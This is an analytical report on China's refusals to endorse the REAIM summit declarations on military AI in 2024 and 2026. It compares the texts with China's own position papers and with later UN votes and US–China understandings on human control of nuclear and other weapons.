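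This is an objection to where the process might lead. The resolution provided for three days of talks and a written summary, and it encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI. It is hard to see how that would restrict an American commander. Klare connects the vote to President Donald Trump's description of a "race" for global dominance in AI, and to technology companies' claims that even mild international controls would hold back their models. If he is right, the administration applied its general view of AI regulation to a resolution that contained very little regulation.

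The explanation also doesn't account for what happened at A Coruña. The delegation said that it welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI "outside the UN", and a REAIM summit fits that description. Washington does not seem to have given a public reason for declining the declaration. Jin thinks it wanted to protect its lead and avoid sharing the rule-making with China. That is plausible, but the previous administration endorsed the Blueprint when the United States also had a lead. The simplest explanation for the American reversal is a change of government in Washington, and China has had no comparable change.

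The two governments' stated positions are almost opposite. The United States rejects a UN role in governing military AI but says it is willing to discuss the subject elsewhere, while China wants the UN to make the rules and distrusts those made outside it. They agree mainly on autonomous weapons. In 2025 the United States called the CCW's expert group, where both countries have a veto, the best forum for that issue, much as China does. Given how far apart their positions are, the fact that both declined the declaration is poor evidence that they did so for the same reason or because of each other.

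Strained relations between Washington and Europe probably affected the result too. RSIS mentions the fear that the United States might annex Greenland, the war in Ukraine, and disputes over regulating large technology companies. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their future relationship with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power may oppose. They also report that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to South Korea.

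These strains help explain why so few countries endorsed the declaration, and perhaps why Washington had little interest in supporting a European-hosted text. They do not explain China's decision, since China had no alliance with the United States to protect. Beijing could even have used the quarrel to appear as the responsible power at a summit of worried American allies, by endorsing a text it could later ignore. Its refusal counts against the idea that it was mainly competing with Washington for reputation, and suggests that it wanted to avoid something about the text or the forum itself.

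### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

After a three-day summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. A crisis line could help if one side's system fired by mistake, but it would not restrict what either side builds.

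Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said competition between the two countries had no bearing on the agreement. The US Commerce Department had taken further steps that week to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

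Bessent's account gives only the American side, but it fits what Xi said in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

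The scope of the understanding is also uncertain. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. Launching an invasion is clearly a major operation, but a drone's choice between two lorries during that invasion probably isn't, and most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns choices like the drone's. On the narrower reading, the understanding goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden, which concerned nuclear weapons, but places no requirements on either army's ordinary targeting.

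The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting is consistent with both explanations. China and the United States accepted the same principle at the same time, as we would expect if each was waiting for the other. The principle was also so general that neither had to change its plans, as the critics would expect. Because the meeting took place nine months after A Coruña, it is weak evidence of China's reasons in February.

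Some people in China want the two powers to deal with military AI between themselves. Yang reported that Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, said at the Tsinghua event where Geiss spoke that China and the United States should lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe. Zhou does not speak for the government, and his proposal is hard to reconcile with its demand for universal participation. The two countries already have unofficial contacts. During the A Coruña summit, staff of the UN disarmament institute met members of Tsinghua's security centre to discuss confidence-building measures and the centre's unofficial US-China dialogue, according to UNIDIR (2026).

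### Four questions that separate the explanations

1. Did China change its mind because the documents changed, or because its relations with the United States did? If the critics are right, the Blueprint of 2024 should contain something unwelcome to China's forces that was missing from the Call to Action of 2023.

2. Does the A Coruña Declaration ask for anything that China has rejected elsewhere? If it does, the critics have a motive to point to. If the declaration mostly repeats China's own principles, an objection to its content is difficult to sustain, and Beijing's complaint about the forum becomes more believable.

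3. Does China accept in the General Assembly what it declined in Spain? In December 2025 it voted for the resolution on military AI that the United States opposed, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that Beijing moves only when Washington does. But the vote supports Beijing's own account only if the resolution asks for about as much as the declaration.

4. Does China's definition of a forbidden weapon leave out the systems that its own forces are developing? If so, the critics' case becomes much stronger, especially if China's definition is narrower than those of other military powers. If the other powers protect their own projects in the same way, China's definition tells us less about why it refused to endorse.

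## Was the refusal new? China at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

China endorsed the document from the first summit, at The Hague in 2023, but refused to endorse those from Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The list of endorsers that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published for the first summit has 57 names, including China. In *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), China's state broadcaster CGTN, citing Reuters, also reported that more than 60 countries signed, "including China and the U.S."

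For the second summit, the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) lists 61 supporting states in total but does not name them. Joyce Lee of Reuters, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, counted China among roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not back the Blueprint. Beijing does not seem to have disputed this, and even the Global Times, which accused Reuters and others of hyping the matter, did not deny it. China is also absent from the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of the 45 states that had endorsed the third document by July 2026.

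China's refusal in 2024 looks more unusual than its refusal in 2026. The number of endorsers rose from 57 to 61 between The Hague and Seoul, even though China dropped out. In 2026, 24 of the 57 names on the Dutch list were missing from the Spanish one, including the United States, Malaysia, Mongolia, Qatar and Serbia. China was therefore one of many governments at A Coruña that had endorsed an earlier REAIM document but not this one, and any explanation of its conduct also has to account for its refusal in Seoul.

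### How the 2023 endorsement dropped out of the news

China had endorsed at least one REAIM document before the A Coruña summit, though readers of the press coverage could easily conclude that it never had. The mistake seems to come from a single sentence.

In her 2024 story, Lee described the two summits separately. About 60 nations "including China" had endorsed a modest "call to action" in The Hague, she wrote, and about 60 had now endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul, without China. In February 2026, Waldersee covered both meetings in one sentence, writing that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a modest blueprint "without legal commitment". Lee had used "modest" and "without legal commitment" to describe the Hague document, while the blueprint and China's absence belonged to Seoul. The mix-up was easy to miss because both totals were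 about 60.

Other outlets then repeated the error. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, in India's Free Press Journal, has nearly the same wording and leaves China out of both summits. Newspapers around the world reprint or adapt Reuters stories, so an error in one can spread widely.

On the day the Seoul summit closed, the Hong Kong edition of China Daily, a state-run newspaper, published a version of Reuters' *South Korea summit drafts 'blueprint' for AI use in military* (2024) that mentioned neither China's refusal in Seoul nor its endorsement the year before. The newspaper may have cut both facts, or it may have printed an early Reuters draft, since the story wrongly places the 2023 summit in Amsterdam and Lee's version does not.

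China endorsed one of the three documents, in 2023, so a general dislike of such texts is not enough to explain its behaviour. We also need to know what was different that year.

### The Hague: an easy document to endorse

Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led the delegation to the first summit and spoke at its high-level session on 16 February 2023. According to *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, published by the Shanghai news site SHINE, he opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony" through AI. He asked for a stronger voice for developing countries and objected to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, probably a reference to American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. He also mentioned the two position papers on AI that China had submitted to the UN.

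Nearly all of this reappeared in Li Chijiang's speech at A Coruña or in China's other statements of the same period. Tan went further than Li on the United Nations. He wanted it to be the "main channel" for governing AI, whereas Li asked only for support for its "due role". Both phrases come from summaries rather than full transcripts, so the exact wording may not be reliable. Still, China stated its view about the proper forum from the stage in 2023 and endorsed the summit's document the same day.

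China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of refusing to endorse rules made outside the UN. The best reply is that the Call to Action contained hardly any rules.

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 numbered points. The first 16 mostly record what the endorsers recognise, such as the limits of their own understanding and the need for "myth busting" about military AI. The other nine are the call itself, in which the endorsers invite states to write national strategies, ask universities for research and encourage companies to share good practices. The closest the document comes to a promise about human control is "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". It does not mention nuclear weapons.

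Some of the wording would have suited China. The endorsers recognised that adopting AI too late could put a country at a military disadvantage and that adopting it too early could cause harm, and China had warned against "premature use" in its 2021 position paper. They also wanted developing countries in particular to benefit from exchanges on the subject. By the Dutch government's account, endorsing committed a country to little. In its *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the listed countries only "underline the need" to put responsible use higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help.

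Critics at the time thought this was far too little. In *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Sterling (2023) reported that human rights experts and academics complained that the document failed to deal with AI-guided drones, weapons that kill without human intervention, or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The last complaint is slightly unfair, since the introduction mentions unintended escalation as a concern, though the document proposes no measure against it. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Sterling that states could develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'".

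Her objection also explains why the document was safe for China. A government could endorse it and continue every weapons project it had without contradicting the text. Israel, however, took part in the summit and did not endorse, so even a text this mild had drawbacks for at least one government.

Chinese experts were already suspicious of the term "responsible AI". Zhu and Su published their criticism of it on 23 March 2023, five weeks after the summit. They wrote that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action but did not mention that China was one of them. Their report gives the impression that China's endorsement was a minor courtesy, which it may well have been.

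### Seoul: full participation, no endorsement

The second summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, was larger in diplomatic terms. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a South Korean news report, puts attendance at 1,952 people from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials. Sixty-one countries, nearly two thirds of those present, endorsed the Blueprint, compared with about two fifths on the closing day at A Coruña. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted that India and Israel also attended in Seoul but declined to endorse the Blueprint.

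China took part in the event, sending a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department. According to the Global Times, which cited the state news agency Xinhua, he asked all countries, "especially the major powers", to be prudent, to respect one another's security concerns and to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He also encouraged them to assess risks, train personnel and manage systems by grade.

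Chinese academics also took part. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy brought a group of experts at the invitation of the South Korean foreign ministry, according to its account of the summit (CISS, 2024). The centre ran its own session on security and governance, with speakers from Peking University, the American AI company Anthropic and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, also spoke at a session that the UN institute organised with Microsoft.

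In the published transcript, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), nobody asked why China had not endorsed the Blueprint. Dragon TV, a Shanghai station, noted that China had attended the summit and asked, "Could you share more details with us?" Reuters asked about European companies and floods in Vietnam, and the French agency AFP asked about the American presidential debate. Fox News wrote that Mao had been "pressed for details", which suggests a more confrontational exchange than the one in the transcript.

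Mao did not mention the Blueprint. She said that China wanted countries to agree through dialogue on how to standardise military uses of AI and to build an "open, just and effective mechanism" for governing its security. Chinese diplomats use such phrases so often that this one is weak evidence that China objected to the Blueprint on those grounds. AFP had also asked the Chinese embassy in Seoul for comment and received no immediate answer. China thus left its first refusal unexplained, much as it did its second.

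The hosts took the gap in support calmly. Brekelmans, the Dutch minister, told Lee that "we will never have the whole world on board". He then asked how to deal with the fact that "not everyone is complying", although the document imposed no obligations, and said that governments should discuss the problem openly. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, presented the Blueprint at the close as a joint achievement with the "unequivocal support" of more than 60 countries, according to his ministry.

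Giacomo Persi Paoli, who worked on security and technology at the UN disarmament institute, was more worried about pace. He called the Blueprint an incremental step and warned Lee that "going too fast, too soon" could put many countries off.

### The clause on nuclear weapons

Press coverage quickly settled on nuclear weapons as the explanation. The American magazine Fortune ran AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) also treated the Blueprint mainly as a promise about nuclear weapons. Both are misleading about the document as a whole. Only the fifth of its 20 paragraphs deals with nuclear weapons, and part of that paragraph is about keeping AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction.

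The relevant clause was still new. The Blueprint, which REAIM (2024) issued at the summit, calls it "especially crucial" that states keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world without such weapons. When AFP quoted the clause, it used an ellipsis in place of the words about informing and executing decisions, which a nuclear power would read most carefully.

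Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe three areas where armed forces use or could use AI: attack warning, targeting and decision support. Suppose a satellite feeding a nuclear command system detects heat from what might be a missile launch. Software classifies it as an attack, a second program works out the likely targets, and a third ranks the possible responses. A president then reads the result and decides whether to fire.

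A rule that people must control the decision applies to the president. The clause in the Seoul Blueprint also covers the steps that inform the decision and the transmission of the order to carry it out. A state that let software alone judge whether an attack was under way would satisfy the first rule but arguably break the Blueprint's.

The difference matters in practice. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system reported an incoming American missile, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If a program had been in his place and passed the warning on, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision, but they would have made it on false information and with only minutes to think.

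China had several possible reasons to dislike the clause, one of which was the source of its wording. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that the United States, France and the United Kingdom had used the same formula in a joint paper in August 2022. In Seoul, China would have been endorsing a sentence about its most sensitive weapons that three Western nuclear powers had written for themselves. Given how much Chinese experts complain about Western rule-making, the source may have mattered as much as the content.

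Another possible reason is that China's arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. A country with fewer weapons has more cause to fear that a surprise attack could destroy them before it can respond. Su and colleagues explain that fear of missing an incoming strike can push states towards wider and faster use of AI in warning systems. China might therefore want to keep that option open. This is an inference about incentives and does not show that China has such a plan.

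Third, China had apparently refused a similar request before. According to GZERO Media, the White House had disclosed that Beijing would not commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. Earlier that summer Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the US National Security Council, had said that "all countries around the world should sign up" to that principle. Experts told the outlet that China had signalled support for human control of powerful weapons in general but had avoided direct official statements about nuclear ones.

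In September 2024, the nuclear clause was a sensible guess at why China had not endorsed the Blueprint, but no Chinese official had given it as the reason. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan all endorsed the Blueprint with the clause in it. They could do so comfortably because "involvement" is vague. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have yet to define which actions this covers.

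### What China accepted after Seoul

On 16 November 2024, less than ten weeks after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China thus publicly accepted something close to what it had declined in Seoul. The table compares the texts.

| Text | What people must control | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Did not endorse |
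| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | No clause on human control of nuclear use | Did not endorse |

The understanding weakens the claim that China turned down the Blueprint because it wanted to let machines launch nuclear weapons. A government with that ambition would be unlikely to have its president disown the idea two months later. But the understanding does not rule out a narrower objection, because the leaders spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China therefore accepted a rule that, in the example above, covers the president but not the software that warns him.

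The setting was also different. In Seoul, China would have been one of more than 60 endorsers, while in the bilateral statement it and the United States made the same commitment at the same time, on an equal footing. Beijing may have preferred to give the assurance where it received something in return. We can't tell from the outcome whether the wording or the setting made the difference.

A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, which "demands" human control and oversight of the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders to nuclear forces, including systems that use AI. It also urges nuclear powers that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines stating that such systems will not start a nuclear attack by themselves, and to inform other states about them voluntarily.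 According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the vote on 1 December 2025 was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. China abstained, although the resolution takes note of China's understanding with the United States and urges other countries to make similar declarations.

Like the Blueprint, the resolution covers much more than the final decision. China's record is therefore consistent with a preference for the narrow version, since it agreed to a text that covered only the decision but held back when the text also covered the systems around it. But an abstention doesn't show which part of a text a government dislikes. China could have objected to the demand itself, to the request for published doctrine, or to the scope of the phrase "command, control and communications", which states understand differently.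 Su and colleagues write that in China it refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning and planning.

The other nuclear powers' votes make it even harder to infer much from China's abstention. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The three Western powers support the principle behind the resolution. They had written the broad formula that appears in the Blueprint, and the resolution quotes part of it as French and British policy. As RSIS observed, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, and China's abstention was the milder choice. It does not show that China wants machines in charge of its nuclear weapons, any more than Britain's vote against the resolution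 shows that about Britain.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, held their review conference in 2026. The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, cites national reports for the conference in which the United States, Russia and France addressed human control. The American report repeated the broad formula and promised a human "in the loop" in all cases. For China, the survey cites only the understanding with Biden and the white paper of November 2025, in which Beijing wanted "all relevant weapons systems" under human control without singling out nuclear ones. The survey is short and may have missed a Chinese statement at the conference, but there is no sign that China moved beyond the narrow commitment of 2024.

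### Why the clause cannot be the whole explanation

The A Coruña declaration dropped the nuclear clause. RSIS, which compared the declaration with the Global Commission on REAIM's proposals, found the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. China still did not endorse the declaration, which suggests that the clause had not been its only obstacle.

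The 2026 refusal rules out any single explanation for both years that depends on the clause. The clause may still have been enough to stop China from endorsing in 2024, with something else stopping it in 2026.

The declaration's wording could also support the nuclear explanation, though the argument seems strained. In the text on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, the endorsers build on the Call to Action and the Blueprint, and are convinced that it is time for "operationalization of the principles reflected in these documents". Chinese officials could have argued that endorsing this would mean accepting the Blueprint after all, including its nuclear clause. But the endorsers invite others to act "as applicable", and China could have joined while saying that it did not consider itself bound by a document it had declined to endorse.

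The behaviour of other countries also suggests that the nuclear clause was not governments' only objection. Most of the thirty or so that declined in Seoul have no nuclear weapons, so a limit on nuclear command would not have restricted them. Israel had already declined in 2023, when there was no such clause. India, which has nuclear weapons, declined the documents of both 2024 and 2026 even though it accepts the principle of human control. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that India's nuclear decisions "will remain under human control".

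The clause probably made China less willing to endorse the Blueprint, and may have been the deciding reason it did not do so in Seoul. But the clause does little to explain China's attitude to REAIM as a whole.

### What else changed between 2023 and 2024

Nineteen months passed between the two summits, and several other changes could have affected China's decision.

In February 2023, Tan could point to two Chinese position papers. By September 2024, China also had Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and the five principles. When Dragon TV asked about Seoul, Mao cited the initiative first and then the principles. Chinese diplomats now had a reason to use each summit to promote these texts, and less reason to support someone else's. But a government can endorse a modest declaration and still promote its own ideas, so the new texts probably removed a motive for endorsing rather than created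 one for refusing.

The United States had also built a separate coalition. At the Hague summit, Bonnie Jenkins, an American under-secretary of state, presented a framework that became the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which China did not join. Analysts told Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

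This matters for Seoul because the Blueprint acknowledges the American declaration by name, in a list that also includes the expert group on autonomous weapons and other UN-linked bodies. The Call to Action had referred only to "international initiatives". The Blueprint also stresses that these efforts should complement one another. Acknowledging the American declaration would not have meant joining it, but China would have been giving a US-led project a place alongside the UN forums it considers the proper ones. An objection on these grounds, unlike one to the nuclear clause, would fit what Chinese officials and experts say in public about Western rule-making, although nobody in Beijing seems to have raised it against the Blueprint.

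The document's intended use had also changed. South Korean officials told Lee that they planned to use the Blueprint as the basis for raising military AI at the General Assembly that October. A government that had endorsed it in September would have found it awkward to dispute the same wording in New York a month later. By declining, China remained free to negotiate at the UN, where it wanted the rules made. This explanation accounts for both China's full participation in Seoul and its refusal at the end.

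The delegations' rank and expertise probably matter less. An ambassador represented China in 2023, while specialists from the arms control department came in 2024 and 2026 and may have read the drafts more critically. But such a decision would normally need Beijing's approval, whoever led the delegation.

Finally, even leaving nuclear weapons aside, the Blueprint was meant to be more demanding than the Call to Action. Brekelmans told Lee that it set out what kind of risk assessments states should make and how they could build confidence in one another. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) also called it a step forward, but warned that it would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it. Both judgements can be right, since a document may do too little to change how armies behave and still be detailed enough for other governments to ask an endorser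 what it has done about it.

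## Does the declaration ask for anything China has rejected?

The A Coruña Declaration contains almost nothing that China has publicly rejected. Much of it overlaps with principles China had already published. Most of the rest covers administrative practices, such as keeping audit trails and arranging visits, which China's main papers on military AI do not mention.

### What the 28 paragraphs contain

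The Pathways to Action, which REAIM issued at the summit, begins with seven paragraphs on the benefits and risks of military AI, the endorsing states' view of REAIM's purpose, and related work at the UN. Its 21 recommendations follow in paragraphs 8 to 28. Waldersee counted 20 principles, perhaps because the last paragraph concerns only the hosts of future summits.

Five paragraphs deal with law and general practice. States should comply with international law and remain accountable for what they do and fail to do. They should plan for responsible use from the start of a project, which the endorsers call "responsible by design". The endorsers also warn that AI may improve faster than the methods for checking it, and they mention artificial general intelligence (systems that match human abilities) and superintelligence (systems that far exceed them). Neither term appears in the documents from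 The Hague and Seoul.

The nine paragraphs on national measures are the most detailed. Suppose an army wants a drone that finds enemy artillery by itself. Under these paragraphs, soldiers should help to develop and test it, and its operators should train on it before using it. The army should consider the risks beforehand and record which uses it has tested the drone for, so that a commander can see whether it has been tested in towns. Lawyers should review the weapon, and engineers should protect its data from tampering. The army should keep records throughout the drone's life, including reports of incidents, and make clear who in the chain of command is responsible for it. The defence ministry might also appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer" to coordinate this work.

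Three paragraphs on relations between states cover shared understandings of what military AI does, voluntary confidence-building measures, and help for countries with less expertise. The last four concern companies, universities and civil society, and mostly recommend research and cooperation.

The declaration's verbs vary in strength. States should "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but they need only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the appointment of a responsible officer. The declaration invites states to take all of these steps "as applicable", so a state could endorse it and decide that some items did not apply.

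### The declaration beside China's own papers

The table compares the declaration with three Chinese texts: the Foreign Ministry's 2021 position paper, its five principles of 2025, and China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the CCW's expert group. "Agreed" means both sides want broadly the same thing, even if the wording differs.

| Subject | Pathways to Action | China's papers | Result |
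|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Decision-support systems should not replace human judgement; human involvement depends on context | Relevant weapon systems must be under human control, and people should be able to suspend them at any time | Involvement agreed; control only in China's papers |
| Human responsibility | States and individuals, rather than machines, bear responsibility | Humans always bear final responsibility | Agreed |
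| Humanitarian and human rights law | Comply with both | Comply with humanitarian law and "other applicable" law; respect human rights | Agreed |
| Legal review of weapons | Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | New weapons must comply with the law; no review procedure | Only in the declaration |
| Testing | Write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement | Build a testing system based on levels of risk | Agreed |
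| Audit trails and incident reporting | Maintain both | Nothing | Only in the declaration |
| National responsible officer | Encourage states to appoint one | Nothing | Only in the declaration |
| Sharing policies and visits | Share policies and review methods; explore visits, subject to national security | Policy dialogue, case studies and workshops; nothing on visits | Exchanges agreed; visits only in the declaration |
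| Absolute military advantage | Nothing | States should not seek it | Only in China's papers |
| Role of the UN | Notes the UN's work without giving it a leading role | Support the UN's "due role" and build rules on broad consensus | Only in China's papers |

No row shows a direct contradiction between the declaration and China's own papers. China could have done everything the declaration asks without withdrawing anything in those papers, and could have kept arguing for the points the endorsers left out.

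### China's wording on human control is stricter

The declaration never uses the phrase "human control". The nearest equivalent is in paragraph 12, under which decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. The degree of human involvement should be "appropriate", given the operational context, the system's capabilities, the operator's training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits.

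China's published rule for weapons is firmer than the declaration's. For example, a drone might attack vehicles on its own in a region where the enemy jams radio signals. Under China's 2021 wording, its operators should try to ensure that they can suspend the attack at any time, but under paragraph 12 a government could argue that the jamming, the absence of civilians and the drone's good test results made very little human involvement appropriate. China kept to its position after the summit. In June 2026, according to Fudan University, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times".

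However, paragraph 12 also covers a problem that China's rule may miss. The rule applies to "weapon systems", and a program that recommends targets is not obviously one. Suppose such a program lists a hundred buildings and an officer approves each after a twenty-second glance. A person has ordered every strike and could have called it off, so the army has probably met China's standard. It is much less clear that the program has only supported the officer's judgement.

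Chinese officials have also objected to this kind of dependence, though not in the three papers. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin criticised "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death, according to China Daily (2026). The two positions are therefore close on decision support as well.

The weakness of paragraph 12 was probably not why China refused to endorse the declaration. A government can endorse a loose standard and still apply a stricter one at home, and no Chinese official seems to have complained about the paragraph. China has since accepted similar language, if Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, reported by AsiaOne, is right. He spoke of humans being "involved", which is the declaration's standard, while China's papers require human control.

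### Records, officers and visits

Critics say China refused to endorse the declaration because it wants to avoid scrutiny of its forces. That explanation depends on the items that appear only in the declaration, and nearly all of them concern procedure.

An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct a decision later. If an officer approved a strike on a wedding because software recommended it, investigators could use the trail to find out which version of the software was running, what data it used and what the officer saw on the screen. Without such records, it is hard to apply China's own principle that humans bear final responsibility, because nobody can show which human made the mistake. In its 2021 paper, China also asked states to set up an "accountability mechanism" for AI, which would be hard to run without records. The recommendation therefore adds detail to China's position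 more than it departs from it.

Audit trails would not necessarily reveal anything to outsiders either, because under paragraph 18 an army could keep the records and incident reports to itself. A responsible officer would be slightly more exposed to outsiders, because the job would include international cooperation and foreign governments would know whom to contact.

Paragraph 16, on legal reviews, would not have given China a new duty, because Additional Protocol I already requires these reviews. But the paragraph might have drawn attention to how China conducts its own.

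The declaration's main call for openness is in paragraph 23, where the endorsers propose that states share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review, and explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence. They limit both to what is consistent with national security, which each government judges for itself. China has supported milder forms of openness. In 2022 it favoured exchanges through case studies and workshops, and in its November 2025 paper for the CCW it called for more "information exchange and experience sharing" on policy. Li Chijiang promised "policy transparency" at A Coruña. Paragraph 23 also mentions crisis communications, on which China agreed to sign a memorandum with the United States seven months later. Only the visits and the sharing of review methods clearly go beyond what China has supported, and both are voluntary.

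Critics could cite these items as a possible but modest motive for China's refusal. A government that wanted to reveal nothing could have endorsed the declaration and cited national security whenever someone asked for a visit. It would have faced awkward questions, but China already faces those without having endorsed.

Two passages come closer to something China has rejected. One is the list of nine paragraphs on national measures. In its 2022 paper, China wrote that countries should "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" for the autonomous weapons China considers acceptable. A Chinese official who held to that position might dislike the list even without objecting to any single item. But the list leaves much to each state, and the paragraph on legal reviews refers to national laws and procedures.

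The other passage is paragraph 26, in which the endorsers invite states to raise awareness among their own companies of the principles in all three REAIM documents. By endorsing the declaration, China would have joined a request to publicise the Blueprint, which it had declined to endorse in Seoul. That would have been embarrassing, and is a more concrete difficulty than the earlier, general reference to the Blueprint. It still seems a small reason to reject the whole declaration, since China could have said that the paragraph did not apply to it.

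### What China wanted and the endorsers left out

China's warning against absolute military advantage has no counterpart in the declaration. The endorsers list miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation among the risks of military AI, but not an arms race, which REAIM included in the Seoul Blueprint. Their recommendations concern how carefully a state develops and uses its systems, so a country could follow all of them and still try to build forces that no rival could resist.

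This is a substantial omission for Beijing. The balance of power comes first in its 2025 principles, and Li began with it at A Coruña. If China believes the main danger is American superiority, a text about testing and record-keeping deals with a secondary problem. But the omission cannot explain the refusal by itself, because China endorsed the Call to Action, which contained no such warning either.

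The declaration acknowledges more of the United Nations' work than the table suggests. The endorsers took note of the two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, the CCW's expert group and the Secretary-General's report, "particularly States' contributions" to it, which presumably include China's five principles. They did not mention the American-led Political Declaration, which the Blueprint had acknowledged by name. That acknowledgement and the nuclear clause seemed to be the two parts of the Blueprint most likely to bother China, and neither is in the 2026 declaration.

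On the other hand, the 2026 declaration devotes more space to REAIM itself. It describes REAIM as a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas", refers to its "distinct added value" and calls on future hosts to continue the work with industry. In 2023 the endorsers promised only to continue a global dialogue. Beijing wants the UN at the centre of military AI governance, as Jiang repeated in March, and may have been reluctant to endorse praise for another forum. This is the strongest support in the text for China's own explanation, but it is limited because the declaration also says that REAIM should "complement and reinforce" other initiatives and does not claim that it should make binding rules.

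The declaration also partly addresses Jin Liang's complaint about early adopters' lead. In paragraph 24 the endorsers recognise "existing asymmetries" and recommend capacity-building for developing countries and "technology cooperation". Jin is right that this is not a mechanism for offsetting that lead, since it provides no money and obliges nobody to share technology. But China's papers contain no such mechanism either. In its 2021 paper, China makes much the same request as the endorsers, that developed countries help developing ones strengthen their governance.

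### What states left out of the expert report

The Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) had proposed a more ambitious text, *Responsible by Design* (2025). The commission was chaired by Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister. Its 17 commissioners included Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, who also helped draft the report. The commission thanks six governments for comments on drafts: the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. All six had hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit or were about to. This gives some support to the complaint that a small group shapes REAIM's texts, although it is unclear whether the commission also invited China to comment.

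The commission set out three guiding principles: military AI must comply with international law, armies must design and test it systematically, and the people who work with it need enough training and support to make informed decisions. RSIS found all three in the declaration, but only two of the commission's five core recommendations. Those were to base military AI on law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.

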